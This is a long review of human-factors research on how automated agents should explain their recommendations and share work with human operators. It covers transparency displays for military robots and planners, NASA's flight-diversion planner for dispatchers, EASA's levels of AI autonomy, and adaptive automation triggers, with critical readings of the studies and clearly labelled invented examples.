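In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 college students into three groups of 15. The first group saw icons for the robot's battery, mechanical condition, communications and perception, which turned from green to yellow or red as these got worse. The second group also saw coloured zones on the map that marked difficult terrain, jamming or possible shelling, which helped explain the robot's condition. The third group saw all this plus predictions of the robot's condition at the end of the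 route. For this group, faded zones marked uncertain information.

Students in each group watched the robot complete six routes and answered questions about it. When asked why its resources had fallen, students who did not see the zones answered correctly 31% of the time, compared with 86% for those who saw the zones and 79% for those who also saw predictions and uncertainty. The display without zones did not contain the answer, so Boyce and colleagues removed that question from the comparison of all three groups. They found no significant difference in situation awareness between the two groups that saw the zones.

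None of the eight questions asked directly about the robot's condition on arrival, so the predictions had little chance to help. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The results give no reason to add predictions to this display, but they are only weak evidence against predictions in general.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a later experiment on the same robot, led by Anthony Selkowitz, that also asked participants about the robot's future actions. Each participant used four displays while watching a virtual landscape for threats. Adding predictions to the reasons helped participants understand what the robot was doing and foresee what it would do next. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further improvement, and trust fell slightly, though not significantly.

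The display showed uncertainty compactly, using partly transparent blocks. One solid red block and one faint one, for example, meant that the robot would certainly use a small amount of its resources and might use a moderate amount. Participants in both squad-member experiments had to describe the robot's situation, not approve or reject a plan. Knowing that the robot might use more battery than expected is little use to someone who cannot reroute it. In the base-defence task, the same information could change which of two plans a participant chose. This difference may explain why uncertainty appeared more useful there, although the experiments also used different displays and measures.

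### Ways to display uncertainty

People often misjudge probabilities, especially very high and very low ones. Chen's report gives the example of a rise from 0.95 to 0.99, which looks slight. Expressed as odds, the same change is from 19:1 to 99:1, which looks like a fivefold improvement. The same difference between two plans could therefore look small or large to an operator, depending on which scale the designer chose.

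Chen and colleagues offer cautious advice based on a mixed literature. They suggest that designers consider ranges instead of single probabilities, and graphics instead of numbers when operators need to compare the uncertainty of several options. They also recommend training users, particularly on extreme values. In one study of automated air traffic control, showing uncertainty with colours and symbols worked better than giving a single probability. Adding the aircraft's projected paths did not make people significantly more accurate.

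Their advice on wording is more debatable. They recommend that military displays give the chance of mission success, not the chance of failure, because people tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss. A 90% chance of success is the same as a 10% chance of failure, but an operator deciding whether a 10% risk to a patrol is acceptable might give that risk too little thought if the screen shows only the 90%. Designers could test both forms on the actual decision to see whether one makes operators too ready to accept the risk.

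Compressing everything into one symbol causes other problems. Chen's report describes an experimental icon that used panels, colours and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. Users would have to learn many combinations, and two icons with different meanings could look almost the same. An operator short of time may do better with less information in a form they can recognise easily.

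### Does it help to know how confident the agent is?

An agent can be uncertain about the world, such as how fog affects a boat's speed, and still be confident that Plan A is better. Its confidence in the recommendation seems the more useful figure for an operator who has to accept or reject the plan. The 2024 experiment tested whether showing this confidence improves decisions, alone or together with more transparency.

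In this experiment, 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions. For each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel and how easily an enemy could discover the vehicle. The weights of these factors varied between missions, and conditions such as rain changed the scores. An agent called the Recommender recommended one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75% of the time. After every mission, the students learned whether they and the agent had chosen correctly. Operators in the field seldom get this feedback so quickly.

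For half the missions, the display showed only how much importance the agent gave to each factor. For the other half, it also had bar graphs with the agent's final scores and a symbol for each condition the agent had considered. If the agent had overlooked the rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph, so a careful student could find the error. The missions also included some harmless errors so that students could not simply reject every plan in which they found one.

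The fuller display led to more correct acceptances, faster correct decisions and lower workload. It did not help students to reject wrong plans. To separate better judgment from a greater willingness to agree, the researchers used signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of right plans that a student accepts and *F* the share of wrong plans that the student accepts. The function *z* converts each share to its position on a normal curve:

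*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means the student distinguishes right from wrong plans better, and a more negative *c* means the student is more inclined to accept plans. A student who accepts 80% of right plans and 40% of wrong ones would have a *d′* of 1.09 and a *c* of −0.29. If a better display leads the student to accept 90% of right plans but still 40% of wrong ones, *d′* rises to 1.53 and *c* falls to −0.51. The student's judgment has improved and the overall score has risen from 75% to 82.5%, but the student accepts just as many wrong plans as before.

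These numbers are invented, but the experiment found the same pattern. The researchers call it strong support for transparency, which is fair if all mistakes are about equally serious. But if sending the wrong vehicle could get people killed while a needless change of plan only wastes fuel, the display gave no extra protection against the more serious mistake.

One likely reason is that the graphs showed students the agent's result, whereas the simpler display required them to combine the scores, weights and conditions themselves before forming a view. Reading the result off the graph was quicker, but it was wrong whenever the agent was. The students could have checked every symbol on the graph against the map, but the researchers suspect that people do not always examine such information closely enough.

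**Confidence ratings.** About half the students also saw whether the agent was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers had explained that these meant 90% and 60%. Students who saw the ratings performed no better overall, and the ratings did not make the fuller display more effective. The students did use the ratings, taking longer and rejecting more wrong plans when the agent was only somewhat confident, but they also rejected more right ones.

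A confidence rating can be correct and still not help. Suppose the agent is "highly confident" in 50 missions and right in 45 of them, and "somewhat confident" in another 50 and right in 30. A student who accepts every plan makes 75 correct choices. One who rejects every "somewhat confident" plan makes only 65, because those rejections are correct in just 20 missions. The "somewhat confident" plans are still right more often than not, so the rating is useful only if it makes people check those plans more carefully and they can tell which ones are wrong.

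An earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft had better results, with pilots who saw the system's changing confidence less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the system's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it without checking it was a good strategy. Before adding a confidence rating, a designer needs to know how often low-confidence advice is wrong and how the operator could check it.

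### When better displays fail to catch errors

Like the 2024 study, two earlier experiments by some of the same researchers found that transparency improved judgment mainly by increasing correct acceptances, and that it made people more inclined to agree. But in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, more transparency led to fewer correct rejections and made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

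The agent's error rate may help explain the difference from IMPACT. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2023 experiment in which participants knew in advance how reliable the agent would be in each block of missions. More transparency helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. Mercado's agent was right only 62.5% of the time, so its users had good reason to check its advice. Earlier research suggests that people become more likely to rely on automation when its reliability reaches about 70%. A planning agent that the military would deploy should be right far more often than Mercado's, which raises the automation conundrum again.

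The kind of error probably matters too. Mercado's students had received a message that the agent lacked, so they could spot a mistake by comparing the agent's reasons with that message. Participants in the 2024 experiment had to look for a missing symbol or a wrong number among several graphs. A display could make such errors easier to find by marking conditions on the map that the agent had left out, provided separate software can detect the omission.

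Reviews of the wider literature are mostly favourable. The 2024 article cites reviews from 2020, 2022 and 2023 that associate transparency with more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or higher workload. Bhaskara's 2017 review covered only five studies and found more mixed results. Giving reasons generally improved performance, but adding further information sometimes worsened it, and the effects on trust and usability were inconsistent. An average across studies can also hide the problem found in 2024, because accuracy improves whether operators accept more right plans or reject more wrong ones.

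### Does more information overload a busy operator?

Someone with several tasks may have no time to read these displays. Chen's report predicted that more information would raise workload unless the display also did some of the operator's calculations. The experiments support this concern less than one might expect, but most of them did not keep people very busy.

| Experiment | Other tasks | Effect of more information |
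|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Monitoring vehicles and reading messages before each choice | No increase in workload or response time |
| Stowers and colleagues | The same | No increase in workload; conflicting reports on response time |
| Boyce and colleagues | None besides watching the robot and answering questions | No difference in workload |
| Selkowitz and others | Watching for threats | No difference in workload |
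| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | None, but a 25-second limit | Lower workload and faster correct decisions |

Mercado's students did their other tasks before the choice, while they could still gather information for it. This is easier than being interrupted by a radio call while comparing two plans. Selkowitz's participants had to divide their attention, and their workload did not rise, but they did not have to choose a plan. A 2023 experiment, one of those behind the 2024 study, is a better test. Participants managed unmanned vehicles alongside other tasks that the agent did not help with. When the agent was more transparent, they used its advice more accurately without taking longer or having a higher workload, though again mainly because they accepted more of its correct advice.

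In another study, which the 2018 review describes, people used an automated classifier to identify targets. Information about the classifier's uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors improved their performance, but it did slow their decisions and raise their workload.

For a busy operator, the amount of information matters less than the work needed to use it. The graphs in the 2024 experiment saved students some arithmetic, while RoboLeader's convoy operators had to work out what the age of a report meant. Chen's report cites a study in which colours marked information as fully reliable, partly reliable or unreliable. When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people who saw the colours than among people who used the automated aid without them. A colour is quick to read and shows the operator which part of the advice to check.

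None of the experiments in the table deliberately put participants under stress. The time limit in the 2024 study created some pressure, but a student who ran out of time lost only that mission. The researchers note that experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear power plant control and ship navigation, have generally also done better with transparent automation. Operators whose attention narrows under stress could still miss the one reason that would have made them reject a plan.

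## NASA's flight planner for dispatchers following many aircraft

Most people who tested the IMPACT displays were students choosing plans for simulated vehicles. NASA tested similar displays with airline pilots and dispatchers, who were familiar with the kind of decision involved from their own work. Dispatchers are airline staff on the ground who plan flights and follow them until they land. In NASA's simulations, one ground operator followed up to 30 airliners. If weather closed a destination, equipment failed or a passenger fell ill, the operator had to find another airport for that flight while the other flights continued.

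The project grew out of research into flying airliners with one pilot instead of two. Software and a ground operator would take over part of the second pilot's job. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues describe six experiments from this research in *Human-Automation Teaming*. In the first, pilots who sat in separate places became unsure who was flying the aircraft and whether the other had finished a task. In the second, ground operators who helped one captain stopped rerouting their other flights.

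But the scheme would save money only if each operator handled several aircraft. The researchers therefore wanted operators to hand their other flights to a colleague when one needed all their attention, as airlines already do. In the third experiment, with 35 airline pilots, operators who took over a troubled flight after a brief message performed no differently from those who had been following it. The rest of the time, software would help the operator watch the fleet.

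### The planner and its three principles

The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner ranks the available airports when a flight needs a new destination. It grew out of an earlier NASA program that found landing sites for damaged aircraft. It estimates the risk of flying to each runway within 200 nautical miles, based on the weather on the way, the crosswind, the runway's length and surface, and how many people live under the approach path. It also factors in fuel, distance, medical care and the airline's facilities at each airport.

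Another program checks all the flights for bad weather ahead, deviations from the cleared route, faults, and cockpit alerts that the pilot has not acknowledged. It marks each problem red, amber or green by urgency. It also shows whether the operator or someone else should act, so an operator busy with one diversion can leave a problem that the pilot is already handling.

Participants who tried an early version of this ground station liked it but distrusted its risk ratings. One could not tell whether the planner was putting weather, distance or time first, and so relied more on personal judgment. The researchers took their remedy from crew resource management, the training that teaches airline crews to share information and agree on who does what. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, list three principles and the display features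 that put them into practice:

- **Two-way communication.** Operator and software should exchange goals and reasons. A row of sliders shows how much weight the planner gives to each factor, and the operator can move them and ask for a new ranking.
- **Transparency.** A table compares the recommended airports factor by factor. It gives quantities that dispatchers use, such as nautical miles, where the planner itself works with abstract scores.
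- **Operator-directed division of work.** The operator calls one of 13 plays, such as "medical emergency". The play sets the weights and opens a checklist, with the operator's steps in white and the automation's in blue.

In Brandt and colleagues' example of a medical emergency, the planner ranked Cheyenne first because a trauma centre lay three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was farther from the runway. An operator who thought landing sooner mattered more could raise the weight on arrival time.

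Battiste and colleagues let the automation do delegated tasks by itself, but only the human operator may carry out the final action. Shively's *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)* (2021) adds shared situation awareness and meaningful human control to the list of principles.

### A worked diversion

The following example, including its airports and numbers, is invented. A passenger appears to be having a stroke. The operator calls the medical play, which gives 50% of the weight to the ambulance journey, 30% to flight time and 20% to landing conditions. Brandt and colleagues do not give the planner's formula, so the example assumes a weighted average of scores from 0 to 10, shown in brackets.

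| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 18 min (9) | 27 min (6) | 35 min (3) |
| Ambulance to hospital | 25 min (3) | 5 min (9) | 12 min (7) |
| Landing conditions | Good (8) | Fair (7) | Very good (9) |
| Total with the medical play's weights | 5.8 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Total after the operator changes them | 8.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 |

The planner first ranks Birch highest. Then the pilot reports smoke in the lavatory. The operator raises the weight on flight time to 70%, lowers the weight on the ambulance journey to 10%, and asks for a new ranking. Alder moves from last place to first. The operator can take Alder, or still choose Birch if the smoke clears. In NASA's concept, the operator then sends the route to the pilot, who asks air traffic control for approval. The captain must also agree to the diversion, so the operator cannot divert the flight alone.

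Sliders are hard to set because few people know whether flight time deserves 45% or 55% of the weight. The difference can change the ranking. If landing conditions stay at 20%, Alder overtakes Birch when the weight on flight time reaches about 51%. The table in minutes is easier to use because the operator doesn't have to express a preference as a percentage. For a patient, the operator can add the flight and ambulance times, which gives 43 minutes to hospital through Alder, 32 through Birch and 47 through Cedar. With smoke on board, the operator can compare flight times alone.

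In a weighted average, a strength can also offset a serious weakness. If ice reduced Alder's score for landing conditions to zero, Alder would still beat Birch by 6.6 to 6.5 under the new weights. This kind of planner needs firm limits that the sliders cannot override, such as a minimum runway length.

Operators also cannot use the sliders to enter facts. An operator who hears that the hospital near Birch has no stroke specialist on duty could lower the weight on medical care, but that would lower it for all three airports. The operator would do better to ignore the ranking and pick another airport.

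### Pilots checked less when they saw an estimate

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues describe a 2016 test of the planner's explanations with 12 airline pilots acting as ground operators. Under time pressure, each pilot found landing sites for 36 diverted aircraft, six in each of six scenarios. Unlike the operators in NASA's full concept, they did not have to agree on their choices with a captain or air traffic control.

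The researchers compared three displays. The simplest recommended an airport and runway, and listed the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance. The second added the estimated chance of landing successfully, such as 55%. The other 45% was the chance of having to break off the approach and go around, which is much less serious than a crash. The third also gave reasons for the estimate. With all three, the pilots could call up the data behind the recommendation.

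For half the aircraft, the best airport offered at least an 80% chance of landing at the first attempt. For the other half, the best chance was only 40% to 65%. The computer logs recorded what the pilots did:

- With the simplest display, they checked the planner's weather or approach data about 62% to 65% of the time. With the other two displays, they did so 28% to 44% of the time.
- When the planner had a good option, they looked at alternatives in 74% of cases with the simplest display, 38% with the estimate and 37% with the reasons as well.
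- When all the options were poor, they looked at alternatives in about three-quarters of cases whatever the display.

The pilots thus seem to have trusted the planner's risk estimates more than its choice of the best airport. They accepted its recommendation when the estimated risk was low and looked for a better option when it was high. This is a sensible use of limited time if the estimates are sound.

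The added reasons made almost no difference to how much the pilots checked. Unlike RoboLeader's convoy operators, the pilots received no messages that could contradict those reasons. In his interview, one pilot suggested a method for the planner that was effectively the one it already used, so the explanations had not made clear to him how it worked.

In a seven-item questionnaire, the pilots reported more trust with the fuller displays. They followed between 73% and 95% of the planner's recommendations, depending on the condition, and the differences between displays were not statistically significant. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract and conclusion that transparency increased agreement with the planner. Pilots rejected significantly more recommendations when the risk was high.

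The planner always recommended the airport that was best by its own measure of risk, so the pilots lost nothing by checking less, and the experiment could not reveal automation bias. When the planner displayed a good estimate, pilots checked the underlying data only 28% to 34% of the time. If the weather data had been out of date, they might have missed the error in most of the cases they didn't check.

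### Operators preferred the fuller station but took longer

Brandt and colleagues then compared two versions of the whole ground station. Four dispatchers and two airline pilots trained for about three and a half hours, then worked through a 50-minute scenario with each version. They followed up to 30 aircraft and made about six diversions per scenario, for reasons such as a fire, an open cargo door or a sick passenger.

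Both versions included the planner, its ranked recommendations and the plays. Only the fuller version had the table of factors, the sliders and an on-screen checklist; operators using the other version had a paper checklist. Published accounts differ on whether both versions showed the planner's reasons. Brandt and colleagues describe a window with the reasons in both, but Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, list them only in the fuller version. It is therefore unclear whether the study compared having reasons with having none.

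Strybel and colleagues timed the operators and used cameras to see where they looked. The table separates these measurements from the questionnaire answers Brandt and colleagues collected.

| | Fuller version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured, per change of flight plan** | | |
| Total time | 101 s | 64 s |
| Looking at the planner | 54 s | 28 s |
| Looking at the traffic map | 38 s | 21 s |
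| Looking at other displays | 10 s | 16 s |
| **Stated, on a scale from 1 to 9** | | |
| Confidence in the diversions they chose | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Would rely on it for a very hard task with little time | 8.0 | 7.3 |

All six participants preferred the fuller version. They rated it better for keeping up with important events, for efficiency and for reducing workload. They were also significantly more confident in their own choices of airport when using it, but neither rating of reliance differed significantly between versions. One participant said that no dispatcher would be comfortable making a decision without knowing why.

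Yet they took about 37 seconds longer to change a flight plan, a significant difference. Over six diversions, that would add nearly four minutes to a 50-minute scenario. The delay may be worthwhile if it leads to better choices, and it would matter less for a flight avoiding a storm than for one with a fire on board. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time produced better solutions, but they have no measure of decision quality to answer this.

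Operators spent most of the additional time on the planner, partly because they were moving the sliders. Even when they left the sliders alone, they looked at the planner for 42 seconds, compared with 28 in the simpler version, though this difference was not significant. They spent less time on the other displays, including flight instruments and airport charts. This decrease narrowly missed significance, but it resembles the drop in checking that Sadler and colleagues found. If the table of factors contains an error, operators may not find it by studying the table for longer.

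Five of the six operators used the sliders to change the weight on distance when there was a fire in a lavatory, but only one changed any weights for the medical emergency. The preset weights for the fire probably did not match what the operators wanted. Designers could use records of these changes to correct the presets, so that operators don't have to adjust them during a fire.

Operators rated their workload during the scenarios lower with the fuller version, but Strybel and colleagues report no significance test for these ratings. Battiste and colleagues later wrote that the eye-tracking data also indicated lower workload. It's hard to see how, since the operators looked at the planner for almost twice as long.

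The participants were neutral about following the planner without hesitation in general, but with either version they expected to rely on it for a very hard task with little time, when they would be least able to check it. These answers are relevant to work under stress, but they were predictions about the participants' own behaviour, and none of the published results include a measure of stress.

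A study with six participants can show designers that a display is worth developing, but not that it makes flights safer. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, Shively (2017) summarised the work for a NATO group and concluded only that the data suggested potential advantages and disadvantages. His summary is not independent confirmation of the results.

NASA then put the planner, alerts and plays on a tablet in a simulated cockpit. Twelve airline pilots flew three 15-minute scenarios with these tools and three without. Battiste and colleagues found a significant preference for the tools but no difference in the pilots' ratings of workload, trust or situation awareness. They nevertheless wrote in their abstract that the tools reduced workload and produced more trust when appropriate and less when not. The ratings don't support this, though the study may have been too small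 to detect such benefits.

### How European guidance divides authority

NASA's planner was a research project, and an airline that wanted to use a similar one would need its regulator to accept it. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing guidance and rules for AI in aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) distinguished four levels by the relationship between the AI and its user:

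- At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user or any link to decisions.
- At Level 1, it helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide.
- At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, in cooperation or collaboration with people.
- At Level 3, it may carry out operations with little or no human intervention at the time.

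If EASA's definition of AI covers the planner, it seems to belong at Level 1, because it recommends an airport and the operator decides. A version that sent the route to the pilot unless the operator objected would fit Level 2, so the levels differ roughly in whether the system needs the operator's approval before it acts.

The guidance for Levels 1 and 2 dates from March 2024. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed new issue that adds Level 3, where the user may be at a remote location or absent altogether, and accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The agency still called this issue a proposal in its September paper.

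The rules were also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. The September paper lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but does not mention the second or any adopted rule.

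EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the human's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and how the system handles alerts, explanations, overrides and training. It also proposes that an AI tool may not need separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk.

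By that standard, a dispatcher's approval would not automatically count as verification. The pilots who saw the planner's estimates looked at the underlying data less than half the time, and the planner's estimates came from that same data. An airline would have to give the planner wrong data in a simulator and count how many errors its dispatchers caught before it could treat them as an independent check.

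## Moving tasks to the agent when the operator is overloaded

NASA's researchers wanted a dispatcher with one flight in trouble to pass their other flights to a colleague. A naval officer or drone pilot may have no free colleague, in which case only the agent can take over some of the work. In adaptive automation, the system triggers this handover, usually when it detects signs of overload, while in adaptable automation the operator decides when to hand over work.

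Neither approach aims to minimise the operator's workload. Attention slips when people have too little to do, and de Greef and Arciszewski warn in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that this can be as disastrous as overload. The agent should therefore hand tasks back when the workload drops.

### What can trigger a transfer

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list four kinds of trigger for adaptive automation: events, performance, bodily signals and models of the operator. Designers can also combine them. In adaptable automation, the trigger is the operator's request.

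| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A sudden attack activates all of an aircraft's defences | Designers have to foresee the event, and it does not show how well the operator is coping |
| Model of the task | Software estimates workload from the number and type of aircraft nearby | The estimate may not fit this operator's skill or tiredness |
| Measured performance | The operator misses changes on a map | Outside the laboratory, there is often no known right answer to compare with |
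| Bodily signals | Heart rate, eye movements or brain activity | The body reacts late, and people who try harder may show strain while still performing well |
| Operator's request | The operator presses a button | An overloaded operator is likely to neglect this extra task |

De Greef and Arciszewski prefer to combine methods for warships. Their software estimates workload from the number and complexity of the tracks around the ship. It also assesses every track itself and compares its conclusions with the officer's. Many differences may mean that the officer is falling behind.

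Differences between the officer's decisions and the agent's may also mean that the agent is wrong. Suppose an officer has heard by radio that a group of fishing boats is carrying weapons, and marks them as hostile. An agent without this report would disagree about every boat. If it treated the disagreement as a sign that the officer was performing poorly, it would take over the boats it had the least information about. It is safer for the agent to alert the officer to these differences than to take work away because of them.

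An operator can also miss something without being overloaded, so de Greef and Arciszewski propose a safety net called local aiding. If an unidentified aircraft comes within a set distance of the ship, for example, the agent deals with that aircraft only. This trigger is fairly easy to define because the distance shows how much time is left. Relieving a general overload, which they call global aiding, is harder because the agent has to choose which work to take. They recommend taking the work whose loss would least harm the operator's situation awareness.

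### One transfer, step by step

In this invented example, an officer identifies the aircraft around a ship, and an agent can take over the routine ones. The software first measures demand. Every half minute, it counts one point for each routine aircraft and three for each ambiguous one. At 14:00, eight routine aircraft and one ambiguous one make 11 points. Half a minute later, seven routine and two ambiguous aircraft make 13.

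The software then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 12, the agent takes over the seven routine aircraft at 14:00:30. A sound and a short message announce the change, and the agent's aircraft get a different outline on the map. The outline stays, so an officer who missed the message can still see who is responsible for each aircraft.

When demand falls, the agent has to return the task to the operator. A second, lower threshold keeps the task from switching back and forth, as with the flood coordinator's rescue requests. In the right-hand column below, the agent takes over above 12 points and keeps the task until demand drops below 8.

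| Time | Demand | Who identifies routine aircraft: one threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | 11 | Officer | Officer |
| 14:00:30 | 13 | Agent | Agent |
| 14:01:00 | 12 | Officer | Agent |
| 14:01:30 | 13 | Agent | Agent |
| 14:02:00 | 11 | Officer | Agent |
| 14:02:30 | 13 | Agent | Agent |
| 14:03:00 | 10 | Officer | Agent |
| 14:03:30 | 9 | Officer | Agent |
| 14:04:00 | 7 | Officer | Officer |

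The single threshold produces six transfers in four minutes, and the pair of thresholds produces two. If the officer needs ten seconds to take in each transfer, the transfers take up a minute of attention with the single threshold and 20 seconds with the pair. But with the pair, the officer is away from the task for three and a half minutes instead of one and a half. A wider gap between the thresholds means fewer interruptions but more time to lose track of the routine aircraft.

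Two thresholds work only if the software counts all the aircraft, whoever is handling them. After the first transfer, the officer has only the two ambiguous aircraft left, worth six points. If the software counted only the officer's aircraft, the score would drop below 8 and the software would return the routine aircraft at once. The score would then go back to 13, and the agent would take them again.

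An operator's performance and bodily signals may both improve as soon as the agent helps, even if the operator is not ready to work without it. A system that uses these signals to decide when to move tasks to the agent therefore needs another measure, such as the number of aircraft, to decide when to return them.

Returning a task to the officer is harder than taking it away. In de Greef and Arciszewski's design, the agent continuously assesses every track, so it can take over immediately. The officer does not assess the tracks the agent is handling, so when the task returns, they become responsible for several aircraft they have never looked at. A list of the agent's identifications, with the doubtful ones first, would help, preferably shown when the officer has just finished something else.

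### Experiments on adaptive automation

Parasuraman and colleagues tested a performance trigger with 16 people aged 18 to 28. Each participant supervised a drone and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They had to identify 20 targets in the drone's pictures, with six seconds for each, deal with seven stops by the ground vehicle, and answer radio calls addressed to them. They also had to press a key whenever an icon on the map moved, which tested their situation awareness because people easily miss changes on a busy screen.

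Every participant flew missions under three conditions. In one, they worked without help. In the static automation condition, software took over identifying the drone's targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the four icon movements so far. A spoken and written message announced the help, which continued until the mission ended.

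| | No help | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer a radio call | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The first three rows refer to the second half of the missions. All the differences between static and adaptive automation were statistically significant except the one for the questions. The researchers conclude that adaptive automation has benefits beyond those of the help itself.

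The details of the experiment make this hard to accept. When the radio task was difficult, every participant fell below the threshold, so everyone got the help in the adaptive condition too. When it was easy, three participants went without help in their first adaptive mission and one in the second. The software therefore helped in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment and in the same way as in the static ones. Four missions with less help can hardly explain why people noticed a third more icon movements and felt much less busy. The advantage remained when the researchers left out the participants who had gone without help.

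The difference may be due to chance or to some detail of the procedure that Parasuraman and colleagues do not describe. They also give the improvement in icon detection as 54% in one place and 34% in another. The averages support about 35%. The experiment does show that people noticed more when software took over one of their tasks.

Four icon movements are also very few to judge someone by. If each movement is an independent chance, a person who notices half of them in the long run would still notice fewer than two out of four about 31% of the time. A person who notices only 35% would notice at least two about 44% of the time. A system using this trigger would often help the wrong people. More observations would make the trigger more accurate but delay the help.

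Parasuraman and colleagues argue that adaptive automation evens out performance, because the 13 participants who got help in the easier missions caught up with the three who did not. Some catching up was likely even without the help, because people selected for low scores on four trials tend to do better on the next four, while high scorers tend to do worse.

De Greef and Arciszewski use a combined trigger partly because they consider added tests, such as pressing a key each time an icon moves, unworkable outside the laboratory. A warship's crew would not normally perform such tests. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010) describes a trial of this approach with eight naval officers in a realistic command environment. Efficiency rose by 60% overall and by 65% in the more complicated scenarios, and the researchers found no harmful side effects.

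This is better evidence for a warship than a study of students, but eight officers are too few to rule out side effects. If the system caused a problem for one officer in five, a group of eight would include no affected officers about one time in six. A team can also handle tracks faster without judging them more accurately, so higher efficiency does not necessarily mean better decisions.

Which task moves to the agent also matters. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, studied adaptive automation together with intermediate levels of automation. Operators had better situation awareness when the adaptive automation helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions. This fits poorly with the common advice to automate information gathering before automating the choice of action. Perhaps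 people who keep monitoring and acting stay aware of events even when the computer helps them decide. They might still accept bad decisions, so better situation awareness does not justify automating the most serious choices.

### How much help does the operator need?

A system that detects overload still has to decide how much control to take. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four levels of help. The analysis covered 41 people, who each supervised four drones in four five-minute missions. The drones photographed soldiers, and each soldier had to be labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each mission, the participant chose a route without enemies for a supply convoy.

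With manual control, the participant chose every label. With advice, the agent suggested a label but the participant had to select one. With consent, the agent filled in the label and the participant confirmed or changed it. With what the researchers call veto, the agent labelled and confirmed each soldier, and the participant could correct it afterwards. The operator therefore had less authority than with a veto that can stop an action before it takes effect.

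| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Workload fell by nearly seven points between advice and consent, where participants only had to confirm a label. Under veto, where they no longer had to confirm, it fell by just 1.5 more points, which was not a significant difference. Participants also left more of the agent's wrong labels uncorrected under veto than under consent. A designer could therefore respond to overload by making decisions quicker to confirm while leaving them with the operator.

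Accuracy improved by only about one target per mission. In each mission, the agents missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two others, so they got 22 right, or about 85%. If the researchers' score counts all 26 targets, participants with manual control or advice did no better than the agents would have done alone.

Unlike most experiments on displays for supervising agents, this one measured stress, using a questionnaire on distress. Participants reported significantly less distress under consent and veto than under manual control or advice. Distress was slightly higher under veto than under consent. That difference could be due to chance, but some participants disliked having the drones decide for them.

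Trust did not differ significantly between the four levels. But Rebensky and colleagues had excluded six people with extreme scores for trust or distrust, who may have reacted most strongly to a change in control. The wording of the messages also differed. Under advice, a drone "thinks" a soldier is friendly, while under consent it has "marked" him as friendly, which may have made the advice seem less certain.

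The level stayed the same throughout each mission, so the experiment shows what operators gain and lose at each level, but not how they cope when the level changes mid-mission.

### Who decides when control moves

Supporters of adaptable automation compare the agent to a human subordinate. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) describes "delegation interfaces", which let the operator choose when to give the agent a task. The operator knows about every transfer because they ordered it, and the system does not have to guess the operator's mental state.

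But ordering a transfer takes time. Suppose the naval officer needs nine seconds to hand over all the routine aircraft, and would otherwise need four seconds for each one. With seven aircraft, the transfer saves 19 seconds overall, but the officer has to spend the nine seconds first, perhaps while an ambiguous aircraft is approaching. Under that pressure, the officer may well carry on alone. People may also not realise how overloaded they are, just as they can misjudge their own situation awareness.

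The system can avoid this delay by transferring the task automatically, but then the officer may not notice the transfer. They might identify an aircraft that the agent has already dealt with, or assume that the agent is handling one that it has left to them. The first mistake wastes a few seconds, but the second could leave an attacker unidentified.

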